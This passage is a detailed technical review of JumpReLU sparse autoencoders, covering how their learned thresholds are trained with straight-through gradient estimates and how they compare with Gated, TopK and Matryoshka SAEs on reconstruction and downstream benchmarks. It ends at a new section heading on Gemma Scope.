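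Bengio and colleagues presented the straight-through estimator as a heuristic. The derivative it substitutes for the true one may point in the wrong direction, and many substitutes are possible. *Jumping Ahead* gives a reason for choosing a particular one.

### The slope of the expected loss

Training requires the slope of the expected loss, which is the loss averaged over all the text the SAE might process. This average can change smoothly with the threshold even though the loss on each token jumps.

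Suppose the amount of the direction varies evenly between 0 and 1 across tokens, with λ still at 0.04. A threshold of θ costs c² on every token with an amount c below θ, and λ on all the others. The expected loss is

θ³/3 + 0.04(1 − θ)

The expected loss is 0.040 at θ = 0, 0.035 at θ = 0.2 and 0.045 at θ = 0.4. It has no jumps because each token's loss jumps at a different θ. Its derivative is θ² − 0.04, which is zero at θ = 0.2, where the expected loss is lowest.

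Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the slope for any distribution of activations. If one latent's threshold rises from θ to θ + δ, where δ is tiny, the latent stays off for tokens with a pre-activation below θ and stays on for tokens above θ + δ. It switches off only for the tokens in between. If p is the probability density of the latent's pre-activation, these tokens are a share p(θ)δ of the total.

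On each of them, the penalty falls by λ and the squared error loses whatever help the latent was giving. Let d be the latent's decoder direction, and let r be what remains of the activation after subtracting everything else in the reconstruction. The error is ‖r‖² with the latent off and ‖r − θd‖² with it on, so switching it off adds

I = ‖r‖² − ‖r − θd‖² = 2θ d·r − θ²

The expected loss therefore changes by the average of I − λ on these tokens, times their share p(θ)δ. Dividing by δ gives the slope:

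slope = (E[I | π = θ] − λ) · p(θ)

The term E[I | π = θ] is the average of I over tokens whose pre-activation is exactly at the threshold. It measures how much the latent reduces the error when it only just fires. The sparsity coefficient λ is the penalty for each latent that fires. If the error reduction is smaller than λ, the slope is negative and gradient descent raises the threshold; if it is larger, gradient descent lowers it.

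The density p(θ) measures how many tokens have pre-activations close to the threshold. It affects the size of the gradient but not its sign. If no pre-activations fall near θ, the threshold gets no gradient, however badly placed it is.

If the dictionary is orthonormal and the encoder is accurate, d·r equals θ at the threshold. The slope is then (θ² − λ)p(θ), which is zero at θ = √λ, as it should be.

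*Jumping Ahead* writes I more briefly as 2θ d·(x − x̂). This equals the earlier expression, 2θ d·r − θ², if we treat a latent exactly at its threshold as half on, because x − x̂ is then r − θd/2.

### Estimating the slope from a batch

Computing this slope exactly would require the full distribution of activations. A batch is only a sample from that distribution, and almost no token in it will have a pre-activation exactly equal to θ.

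Statisticians handle this with kernel density estimation. In the simplest version, they count the samples in a small window around the point of interest and divide by the total number of samples times the window's width. If 20 of 4,000 samples fall in a window of width 0.01, the density there is about 20/(4,000 × 0.01), or 0.5.

The STE in *Jumping Ahead* uses the same kind of window. When θ rises past a pre-activation z, the JumpReLU's output drops from θ to 0, and the step function drops from 1 to 0. The substitute derivatives spread each drop evenly over a window of width ε, called the bandwidth:

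pseudo-derivative of JumpReLU(z) with respect to θ = −θ/ε if |z − θ| < ε/2, and 0 otherwise

pseudo-derivative of step(z − θ) with respect to θ = −1/ε if |z − θ| < ε/2, and 0 otherwise

The chain rule does the rest. The derivative of the squared error with respect to the latent's activation is −2 d·(x − x̂). Multiplying this by −θ/ε gives 2θ d·(x − x̂)/ε, which is I/ε. The penalty contributes −λ/ε. Averaged over a batch of N tokens, the gradient for the threshold is

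(1/Nε) × the sum of (I − λ) over the tokens in the window

This is a kernel density estimate of the slope derived above. The number of tokens in the window, divided by Nε, estimates p(θ). The average of I − λ over those tokens estimates the other factor. The optimiser therefore gets an approximate gradient of the expected loss, even though the loss on the batch has zero gradient with respect to θ.

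The half-on convention is also a reasonable approximation. For any real token, the latent is either fully on or fully off, but about half the tokens in a narrow window fall on each side of the threshold, so their average is close to what a half-on latent would give.

### One batch by hand

This example uses a batch of four tokens, an orthonormal dictionary with an accurate encoder, and λ = 0.04, so the best threshold is 0.2. The current threshold is 0.3 and the bandwidth is 0.2, so the window runs from 0.2 to 0.4. This bandwidth is far wider than anyone would use on this scale.

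| Pre-activation | In the window? | Latent | d·(x − x̂) | I | I − λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | no | off | not used | not used | not used |
| 0.25 | yes | off | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.35 | yes | on | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 0.90 | no | on | not used | not used | not used |

For the token at 0.25, the latent is off, so the reconstruction lacks 0.25 of the direction and I is 2 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.15. For the token at 0.35, the latent is on and the reconstruction is already correct, so only the penalty contributes. The two tokens' terms sum to 0.07, and dividing by Nε = 0.8 gives a gradient of 0.0875. The gradient is positive, so gradient descent lowers the threshold toward 0.2.

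The token at 0.90 has the strongest activation in the batch, but it doesn't influence the threshold because a small change in θ could not switch the latent off there.

If the threshold starts at 0.1 instead, the window runs from 0 to 0.2 and contains only the token at 0.05. For that token, I is 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01, so the gradient is (0.01 − 0.04)/0.8, or about −0.04, and the threshold rises. With these four tokens, the threshold moves toward 0.2 from either side.

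But the estimate at θ = 0.3 is too small. Two tokens in the window imply a density of 2.5, and θ² − λ is 0.05, so the exact formula would give their product, 0.125. The estimate is lower because the token at 0.25 is well below the threshold, and leaving it out raises the loss by less than leaving out a token at 0.3 would. If pre-activations were evenly spread, this bias would leave the threshold at about 0.227 instead of 0.2. With a bandwidth of 0.001, the error would be about 0.0001.

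A narrow window makes the gradient estimate noisy because few tokens fall into it. Suppose a feature is present on one token in a thousand, and its strength varies evenly over a range of width 0.1 that includes the threshold. A batch of 4,096 tokens then contains the feature about four times, and with a bandwidth of 0.001, one occurrence in a hundred falls in the window. The feature's threshold therefore gets a gradient about once every 24 batches. Long training makes this less of a problem. The SAEs in *Jumping Ahead* trained for about two million batches, enough for some 80,000 such gradients. A commenter on *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, the post that announced the method, suggested reducing the noise by carrying the density estimate over from recent steps.

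Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a range of bandwidths and found that 0.001 worked well across models, layers and sites. They also tried smoother windows, such as a triangle or a Gaussian, which give more weight to tokens closer to the threshold. The window's shape made little difference to the sparsity–fidelity frontier.

### The training loop

Before training, they rescale the language model's activations so that their squared length averages one. This is what allows the same bandwidth and starting threshold to work in different places. Each training step then goes as follows:

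1. Subtract the decoder bias from each activation, apply the encoder's matrix and bias, and pass the result through a ReLU.
2. Keep the pre-activations that exceed their thresholds and set the rest to zero.
3. Decode, then add the squared error and λ times the number of active latents.
4. Average over the batch and compute gradients, using the substitute derivatives for the thresholds and ordinary derivatives for everything else.
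5. Update all the parameters.

The software trains log θ instead of θ, which keeps every threshold positive. Each update then changes a threshold in proportion to its current value, so small and large thresholds can both move at a sensible pace. The optimiser is Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, and the learning rate is 0.00007. If each step raised log θ by about that much, a threshold would take roughly 66,000 steps to grow from 0.001 to 0.1, about 3% of a full training run.

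All thresholds start at 0.001, the same value as the bandwidth. A JumpReLU with a threshold this low is nearly a ReLU, so at first almost every positive pre-activation gets through. The coefficient λ rises linearly from zero over the first 10,000 steps, or about 40 million of the 8 billion tokens in a full run. The researchers initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder but don't tie the two during training. They hold each decoder direction at length one, though they later found that removing this constraint left the frontier unchanged. They set Adam's momentum to zero, which helped slightly. They did not need to resample dead latents.

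The researchers include the ReLU in step 1 to keep negative pre-activations from biasing the gradient estimate in the backward pass. This matters when a threshold is less than half the bandwidth, because its window then extends below zero. The ReLU doesn't change the forward pass, since the JumpReLU would remove negative values anyway.

The code printed in the paper doesn't fully achieve this. The ReLU turns every negative pre-activation into zero. When θ is below ε/2, zero is inside the window, so every token with a negative pre-activation enters the gradient estimate. Each contributes a penalty term, which would probably push the threshold up until zero was outside the window. This may be harmless, or even useful as a lower limit on the threshold, but it differs from the stated purpose.

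Another mismatch matters more to anyone who copies the code. In the text, the step function that counts active latents is applied to the pre-activations, but in the printed loss function it is applied to the latent activations, after the threshold has set some of them to zero. A token just below the threshold then has a value of zero, which is normally far outside the window, so it adds nothing to the penalty's gradient. In the four-token batch, the sum would be 0.11 instead of 0.07. With tokens evenly spread around the threshold, the effect is about the same as halving λ. This shouldn't affect the frontier much, because researchers try many values of λ anyway, but the same λ can produce different sparsity in two implementations.

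### What the penalty leaves alone

The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds, whereas an L1 penalty also trains the encoder. In a JumpReLU SAE, the encoder and decoder get gradients only from the squared reconstruction error, and only through active latents. The thresholds keep the reconstruction sparse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compare this to TopK, where the activation function enforces sparsity and everything else is trained for reconstruction.

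Slightly raising a latent's encoder bias switches it on for some of the same tokens as lowering its threshold would. The expected loss therefore has a slope at the jump for the encoder's parameters too, but the method ignores it, so only the thresholds receive a nearly unbiased gradient. The researchers say this is not necessarily a problem, and their results are good enough that it can't be a serious one for reconstruction. Some later networks, such as those in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), use Anthropic's approach of replacing the step in the penalty with a smooth tanh curve, which also gives the encoder a sparsity gradient.

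Training also takes less compute with the simpler loss, because the decoder runs only once per step. In its announcement, the DeepMind team describes the method as "Gated SAEs++" because it differs from a tied Gated SAE mainly in how it is trained.

### Aiming at a chosen L0

With a penalty of λ times L0, nobody knows in advance how sparse the trained SAE will be. Someone who wants an L0 of 64 has to train several SAEs and see which λ comes closest, whereas with TopK they can simply set K to 64. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the same substitute derivatives can train a penalty that aims at a target:

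λ (L0(x)/L0_target − 1)²

Here L0(x) is the number of latents active on the token. The penalty's derivative with respect to L0(x) replaces the fixed penalty per active latent. With a target of 64 and λ = 1, this derivative is about 0.008 for a token with 80 active latents, which pushes thresholds up, and about −0.008 for a token with 48, which pushes them down. On the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained this way ended close to their target L0, and their trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction was similar to that of SAEs trained with the ordinary penalty.

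As written, the formula applies to each token separately, so it also penalises variation between tokens. An SAE that alternates between 32 and 96 active latents has an average L0 of exactly 64, yet its penalty is 0.25 on every token. This pushes the SAE toward using the same number of latents on every token, as TopK does, so it partly loses the threshold's advantage of using more latents on complicated tokens. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, avoids the problem by keeping the ordinary penalty and adjusting λ during training until L0 reaches the target.

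Training toward a target L0 also doesn't guarantee reaching it. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise to the pre-activations of JumpReLU SAEs with a target L0 of 256. At the two noisiest settings, L0 fell to 122 and 203. The paper attributes the drop to noise pushing pre-activations below the thresholds faster than the sparsity loss could lower the thresholds.

### Bandwidths in later work

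Some researchers still use the original defaults. The JumpReLU SAEs in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) have a starting threshold and a bandwidth of 0.001, with a target L0 of 64. Others use much larger values. *SynthSAEBench* sets both the starting threshold and the bandwidth to 1. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) starts the thresholds of its JumpReLU baseline at about 0.03 and uses a bandwidth of 1. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses a bandwidth of 2 for its transcoders, which are sparse networks that predict an MLP's output from its input.

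These bandwidths differ by a factor of 2,000, but part of the gap may come from a difference in units. Rajamanoharan and colleagues scale the whole activation vector to a typical length of one. Others commonly scale each entry to a typical size of one, which makes a vector with 2,500 entries about 50 times longer. A bandwidth of 0.001 on the first scale equals 0.05 on the second. Even on the second scale, a bandwidth of 1 or 2 would be much wider than that, so the thresholds would get more frequent but more biased gradients.

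*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) describes SAE training as very sensitive to hyperparameters when activations differ in scale between layers and models. Rescaling the activations by their overall standard deviation restored stable training, with thresholds initialized at 0.5.

### ProLU, an earlier learned threshold

A few months before *Jumping Ahead*, Taggart (2024), in *ProLU*, had already used an STE to learn a separate threshold for each latent. The proportional ReLU, or ProLU, takes a latent's pre-activation m, computed without the encoder bias, and uses the bias b only to decide whether the latent fires:

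ProLU(m, b) = m if m + b > 0 and m > 0, and 0 otherwise

This is a JumpReLU with a threshold of −b when b is negative, and an ordinary ReLU when b is positive. It is also very close to the TRec function of Konda and colleagues, as one of TRec's inventors pointed out in the comments.

The gradient with respect to b is zero here too, and Taggart tried two substitutes. The first treats b like a ReLU bias, with a derivative of 1 whenever the latent is active. The second uses an STE that replaces the step function's derivative with 1 for all positive inputs. On active latents, this makes the derivative with respect to b equal to m and changes the derivative with respect to m from 1 to 1 + m.

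Neither substitute has a window around the threshold. Any token on which the latent is active can move the threshold, however strong the activation, but a token just below the threshold has no effect. In the four-token batch above, the STE version would give the most weight to the token at 0.90 and none to the token at 0.25. The update doesn't estimate the slope of the expected loss, because it depends on whether active latents are too large or too small, and hardly at all on what would happen if the threshold moved. Taggart also kept the L1 penalty, which still pushed active latents to shrink.

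ProLU still had a better sparsity–fidelity frontier than standard SAEs, including ones with a square-root penalty in place of L1. Taggart acknowledged not knowing why, having found the gradients by experiment and only later derived them from an STE. Using the substitute only for b, where it is needed, gave significantly worse results. Taggart suspected that the gain might come less from correct sizes than from gradients that happened to point toward a lower L0.

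However, Gao and colleagues, who introduced TopK SAEs, later found ProLU's reconstructions less faithful than those of Gated and TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues left ProLU out of their benchmarks. This result fits the theory, since ProLU has the right activation function but a poorly justified gradient. The comparison doesn't isolate the gradient's effect, though, because the L1 penalty also differs.

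### Smoother alternatives

Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that statisticians' methods for choosing a bandwidth could improve their estimator. Most later work on the problem has instead tried to avoid the jump.

In 2018, before SAEs were used on language models, Louizos and colleagues trained networks with an L0 penalty on their weights by adding random noise to each weight's on-off gate. The probability that a gate is open then changes smoothly with its parameters, so the expected number of open gates has an ordinary gradient. Like the JumpReLU method, this smooths the loss by averaging, but over added noise instead of over the data. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tested a modified version on a toy language-modelling task and found slightly higher loss than with TopK at every sparsity level. That test was on weights, so it is only indirect evidence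 about latents.

Another option is p-annealing, which changes the penalty gradually during training. The penalty on each active latent is its activation raised to a power p, and p falls from 1 toward 0. At p = 1 this is the L1 penalty. At p = 0.1, the penalty is 0.63 for an activation of 0.01 and 1 for an activation of 1, so it is close to a count of active latents. But the result is still a ReLU SAE, so its bias still affects both whether a latent is active and how strong it is. In *Aligned Training* (2026), p-annealing alone left about 27% of latents dead on Pythia-160M. Combining it with that paper's own training method brought the share close to zero.

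The *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) starts from the weights of an already trained SAE and replaces its activation function with a ratio of two low-degree polynomials, whose coefficients can be trained. This ratio is smooth and can closely approximate a JumpReLU. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, its approach can reconstruct better than a JumpReLU with the same sparsity budget, decoder and number of latents.

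All three approaches avoid estimating the slope at a hard threshold. The closest work to improving that estimate is on fine-tuning. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) adds a small set of latents to a language model and keeps the K largest on each token. One of the gradients it compares uses a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, centred halfway between the smallest latent kept and the largest one dropped. The forward pass still makes a hard choice, and the gradient is strongest for latents near the boundary, much as in a JumpReLU SAE. But the curve's width depends on how spread out the latents are on that token, while the JumpReLU method uses a single fixed bandwidth for every latent. The researchers tested this gradient as a comparison and used a softmax-based surrogate for the adapters they reported.

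## Which architecture reconstructs best at a given sparsity, and does it matter in use?

In July 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU SAEs with Gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. At a given sparsity, the JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed the model's activations better than the Gated ones and at least as well as the TopK ones. Other comparisons have since produced a different order, and better reconstruction has often not made an SAE more useful.

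### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

The researchers trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output at layers 9, 20 and 31. For each architecture and site, they trained several SAEs at different sparsity levels, each on 8 billion tokens, by which point the training curves had levelled off. They measured delta loss on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens.

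At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently had a lower delta loss than Gated SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs also had a delta loss similar to that of TopK SAEs, and often slightly lower. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give the sizes of the differences.

The comparison was reasonably fair to the TopK and Gated SAEs. The TopK SAEs had an extra loss term to reduce dead latents. The Gated SAEs were trained in two versions, one with the original loss and one with a later loss that weights the L1 penalty by decoder length. The original loss left about 40% of latents dead at layer 20, even with resampling. The later loss avoided this but gave a similar trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, so dead latents probably don't explain why the Gated SAEs did worse. The low momentum setting may have favoured JumpReLU a little, because the researchers chose it after tests on JumpReLU SAEs.

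They also argue that JumpReLU SAEs take less compute to train, since they don't run the decoder a second time, as Gated SAEs do, or partially sort all the pre-activations for every token, as TopK SAEs do. The difference from TopK may be small in practice, because they trained their TopK SAEs with a much faster approximate sort and found it worked about as well as the exact one.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the JumpReLU SAE "a mild improvement" over existing methods, which seems about right. The published results cover a single model, although preliminary experiments on the Pythia models looked very similar. Part of JumpReLU's lead over Gated SAEs may also depend on a few latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, since Gated SAEs have fewer such latents.

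### Were the latents equally interpretable?

The same paper includes a blinded human study. Five people each rated one latent from each of 81 SAEs, which gave 405 ratings. The SAEs covered every combination of architecture, layer and site, with L0 values near 20, 75 and 150. Raters judged whether each latent mostly responded to a single concept, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". The mix of answers was similar for all three architectures.

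Each architecture had only 135 ratings, so the share of "yes" answers would have had to differ by about 12 percentage points to stand out from chance. The raters saw examples from each latent's full activation range, whereas the earlier study of Gated SAEs had focused on the strongest activations. That made the new study better suited to finding noise among weak activations. But it had no standard SAEs for comparison, so it couldn't test whether a separate threshold removes that noise.

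The automated version used Gemini Flash, one of Google's smaller language models. Gemini Flash read passages marked with a latent's activation on each token and wrote an explanation of what the latent responded to. It used the explanation to predict the activations on the same passages, without access to the true values. The latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

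The study covered 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. JumpReLU latents scored slightly higher on average than Gated ones, but scores varied far more within each architecture than between them. Latents from a JumpReLU SAE with random weights scored much worse, so the test can at least distinguish trained SAEs from an untrained one. The test is less informative about whether an explanation would hold on new text, because Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanation.

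### Anthropic's comparison of Gated and TopK

Anthropic's interpretability team compared Gated and TopK SAEs with standard ones in its June 2024 research update, a month before the JumpReLU paper, and described the work as preliminary. At the same L0, Gated and TopK SAEs had a much lower squared error than standard SAEs and performed about as well as each other. The team had put less effort into optimising these two than into optimising the standard SAEs, which makes the result more convincing.

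The team also scored 100 latents by hand without knowing which SAE each came from. They used one five-point scale for how consistently a latent followed a pattern and another for the pattern's complexity, from a single token up to a theme such as "feelings of togetherness". They found no discernible difference between the SAEs. The team had hidden the weakest activations because those of Gated and TopK SAEs looked different enough to reveal the architecture. This kept the test blind, but it also excluded the activations where a separate threshold should help most.

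In an automated test similar to the one with Gemini Flash, a Gated SAE and a TopK SAE with K = 20 scored as well as a standard SAE that had a far higher squared error. The team noted that the task may have been easier for the newer SAEs because they had fewer weak activations to predict. Together with the ratings from Gemma 2 9B, these scores are fairly good evidence that better reconstruction did not make latents harder to understand.

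### SAEBench and a different order

The broadest comparison came from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds on identical data and scored them on eight metrics. Besides standard, Gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, they included SAEs trained with p-annealing and two newer designs:

- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest pre-activations across a whole batch, so K is an average and individual tokens can use more or fewer latents.
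- A Matryoshka SAE has a nested dictionary. Training requires the first few latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. This encourages the early latents to learn general concepts and leaves the details to later ones.

The main results are for SAEs with about 65,000 latents on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model than the one in the JumpReLU paper. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the highest loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and the standard SAE. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most differences nearly disappeared, and only p-annealing and the standard SAE remained clearly behind.

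TopK beat JumpReLU here, whereas JumpReLU had matched or beaten TopK on Gemma 2 9B. The two studies differ in model, dictionary size and length of training. Karvonen and colleagues trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, one sixteenth as many as in the JumpReLU paper. The threshold for the rare feature in the previous section's example would get only about 5,000 gradients in the shorter run instead of 80,000. A TopK SAE has no thresholds to learn, so short training may hurt it less. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark didn't test it.

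Firm evidence shows that Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs reconstruct better than the standard SAE at equal L0. Anthropic's replication and SAEBench both found this, and SAEBench's reconstruction trends were consistent between Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The order among the newer architectures is much less certain. JumpReLU beat Gated in both studies that included them, but its rank relative to TopK differed between the studies, and at higher L0 the choice hardly matters for reconstruction.

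### The ranking depends on the metric

The other metrics gave different winners.

| Metric | What the test does | Result on Gemma 2 2B with 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Runs the model on the SAE's reconstructions | BatchTopK best below an L0 of 100, standard worst |
| Automated interpretability | Has a language model describe a latent and predict which passages activate it | Scores generally rise with dictionary size for every architecture |
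| Sparse probing | Trains a classifier for a known concept on one or a few latents | Matryoshka best at typical L0; standard best with one latent at an L0 above 200 |
| Feature absorption | Measures how often a latent for a word's first letter misses words it should detect | Matryoshka best; p-annealing beats Gated |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Zeroes latents to remove a bias, such as gender, from a classifier of professions | Matryoshka best, standard worst |
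| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Zeroes latents for one class and checks that classifiers for other classes still work | Matryoshka best, standard worst |
| RAVEL | Swaps latents to change one fact about a city or person and leave others alone | Matryoshka best, standard worst |
| Unlearning | Suppresses latents tied to dangerous biology and checks that other knowledge survives | Standard comparable to the others |

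Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed less well than TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs at low L0, but they led on five of the eight metrics, mostly at an L0 between 40 and 200. They led by 30–40% on SCR and absorption, though the SCR advantage didn't appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work.

A larger dictionary can also improve reconstruction while making an SAE less useful. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability, but most architectures scored worse on absorption and SCR. Matryoshka SAEs' scores on those two metrics stayed steady or improved. Wider SAEs may split a general concept into many narrow ones, so that no small group of latents captures the whole concept. The JumpReLU SAEs in Google's Gemma Scope collection showed a similar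 trade-off at up to a million latents.

No single L0 was best on every test either. Sparser SAEs often had more interpretable latents, while denser ones reconstructed better and scored higher on RAVEL and TPP. The researchers recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

### Why better reconstruction may not help

Gated and JumpReLU SAEs improve reconstruction partly by getting the sizes of activations right, but some tasks don't need the right sizes.

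Sparse probing with one latent is the simplest case. Suppose shrinkage lowers every activation by 0.2, as in the first section's table. A classifier with a cutoff of 0.7 on the unshrunken latent then classifies every input the same way as one with a cutoff of 0.5 on the shrunken latent. Training finds a suitable cutoff either way, so correcting the shrinkage doesn't improve the probe. The match is only approximate in SAEBench, which averages each latent over a passage before training the classifier.

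The unlearning test also does not use activation strength. It selects latents by how often they fire on biology text and on ordinary text, then replaces their activations with a negative value whenever they fire. This may be why standard SAEs do about as well on this test as the others.

Accurate activation sizes should matter more for SCR and TPP, which zero some latents and then add back the SAE's original reconstruction error. If a latent outputs 0.8 when the true amount is 1.0, zeroing it removes 0.8 and leaves 0.2 behind. All the newer architectures beat the standard SAE on both tests, as expected, but they also learn different directions, so the results don't isolate the effect of size.

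A more serious problem is that an SAE can achieve better sparsity and reconstruction by learning worse concepts. Suppose one latent detects mammals and another detects pigs. Both fire on the word "pig", so both add to the L0 penalty. The SAE can halve that penalty by adding "mammal" to the pig latent's direction and stopping the mammal latent from firing on pigs. The reconstruction is just as accurate with one fewer active latent, but the mammal latent now has an unexpected exception. An SAE with more of this problem, called feature absorption, can look better on the sparsity–fidelity frontier.

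An unlimited dictionary could have one latent for every activation the model ever produces. Karvonen and colleagues point out that it would reconstruct each one perfectly with an L0 of 1, yet explain nothing about the model.

Anthropic's team had earlier replaced the L1 penalty with one based on tanh, a function that levels off as its input grows, so the penalty shrinks large activations less. This improved both L0 and loss recovered, but the team abandoned the method because its latents were harder to interpret. Later results with Gated and TopK SAEs made the team less sure of this judgement, at least for large and very sparse SAEs.

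The team also warned that reducing shrinkage could lower the squared error without changing the directions an SAE had learned. Reduced shrinkage can't fully explain why Gated SAEs reconstruct better, since rescaling standard SAEs closed only part of the gap. Still, the warning is a good reason not to assume that every drop in error means a better dictionary.

### How far can the benchmarks be trusted?

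The metrics meant to measure usefulness also have problems. Chanin (2026), who had worked on SAEBench, audited six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

One part of the audit scored the same JumpReLU SAE five times with different random seeds. Any variation between the scores is noise, and it sets the smallest difference that can be trusted between two SAEs scored once each. This threshold was 0.035 for probing with one latent, where accuracy averaged 0.722, and 0.031 for SCR with 10 latents, where the score averaged 0.174. For TPP with 50 latents, it was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094, so a single comparison would be almost uninformative.

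SCR and TPP also failed more basic checks. With 500 latents zeroed, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would mean training made the SAEs worse. On artificial data with known features, Chanin compared 35 trained SAEs with a perfect one built from the true features. The perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the trained ones on SCR with 10 latents. TPP with 10 latents was essentially uncorrelated with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

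This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs but doesn't remove it. Two of their five wins were on SCR and TPP. The SCR lead is probably too large to be noise, but it is weak evidence of quality because SCR can rank a perfect SAE below flawed ones. RAVEL's overall score and sparse probing did better in the audit. Chanin did not audit absorption, because it measures one specific fault rather than overall quality.

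The most reliable metric was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. It separated BatchTopK from Matryoshka SAEs well but was worse at separating four variants of the Matryoshka design. Only 7 of 34 scores clearly distinguished those variants, and 4 of the 7 measured reconstruction. Researchers can therefore rank SAEs much more precisely by reconstruction than by usefulness. Some of the reversals in SAEBench may be noise, and a small practical benefit from better reconstruction could easily have gone unnoticed.

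Tests on artificial data show more clearly why reconstruction alone is an unreliable measure of an autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues report that three of four leading architectures recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance in the activations.

### DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team included several inventors of the Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. They wanted to know whether SAEs could already do something useful that simpler methods could not.

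The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings designed to get past a model's refusals. Others looked dangerous but were harmless, such as a request to count the words in a harmful question. The training set had 4,046 prompts. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and dangerous-looking but harmless requests that had not appeared in training.

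The usual method for such a task is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. The team hoped that a probe limited to a few SAE latents would generalise better because it would be less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data. They used Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

Linear probes on the full activations were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the probes on full activations.

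The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, with no limit on the number of latents. These probes still did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE must have discarded information that mattered for the task.

A more faithful SAE would in principle help with this, but lower average error may not be enough. An SAE trained on ordinary text can lower its error by reconstructing common patterns better while still missing what distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The gain from chat data fits this explanation, because it came from changing the training text, not the architecture. The experiment didn't compare JumpReLU with other architectures, so it doesn't show whether another would have kept more of the missing information.

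Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and negative results from other groups. They recommend that future work focus much less on "hill-climbing on sparsity reconstruction trade-offs" and more on the faults that limit SAEs in use. But they found the SAEs helpful for checking their own data. The latents revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end, which a probe could have used as a shortcut.

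*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports another negative result. The researchers tested probes under difficult conditions, such as scarce data or mislabelled examples. SAE probes beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement. Simple methods could also find accidental patterns and poor-quality data about as well as SAEs could. The accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks, despite the progress of newer architectures. It also reports that apparent advantages for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough baseline.

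### What probing leaves untested

Some researchers thought DeepMind had concluded too much from the probing result. Marks argued that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few human-understandable concepts, and that they might not, even if an SAE finds every concept correctly.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but one this large suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. They also stressed that the decision rested on many results, including how few convincing successes there had been elsewhere. I think both points can be true, because a task can be a fair test of whether an SAE is useful in practice without being a good test of whether it has found the model's own concepts.

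Another commenter made the related argument that a linear probe learns the human definition of harmful intent from labelled examples, while an SAE learns without labels and may find a slightly different concept that the model uses. The SAE would then score worse than the probe on the human labels despite describing the model correctly. The commenter suggested testing whether latents predict the model's behaviour, such as refusing a request.

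Several participants still saw SAEs as useful for exploration. One compared them to clustering algorithms, which can reveal patterns worth investigating even if the clusters aren't the categories the model uses. An SAE could help with exploration without an especially accurate reconstruction, but it would still have to compete with ways of generating hypotheses that take fewer resources.

Marks sees more promise in cases where nobody has the labelled data that a linear probe needs. One example is a classifier that predicts people's professions but relies partly on their gender. A person can read descriptions of the SAE latents the classifier uses and remove the ones about gender, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on the same task, and Marks accepts this as a reason to be less confident that the SAE method will work on harder problems.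 The argument for SAEs still applies where no such shortcut exists.

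## How did Gemma Scope and other open collections adopt learned thresholds?

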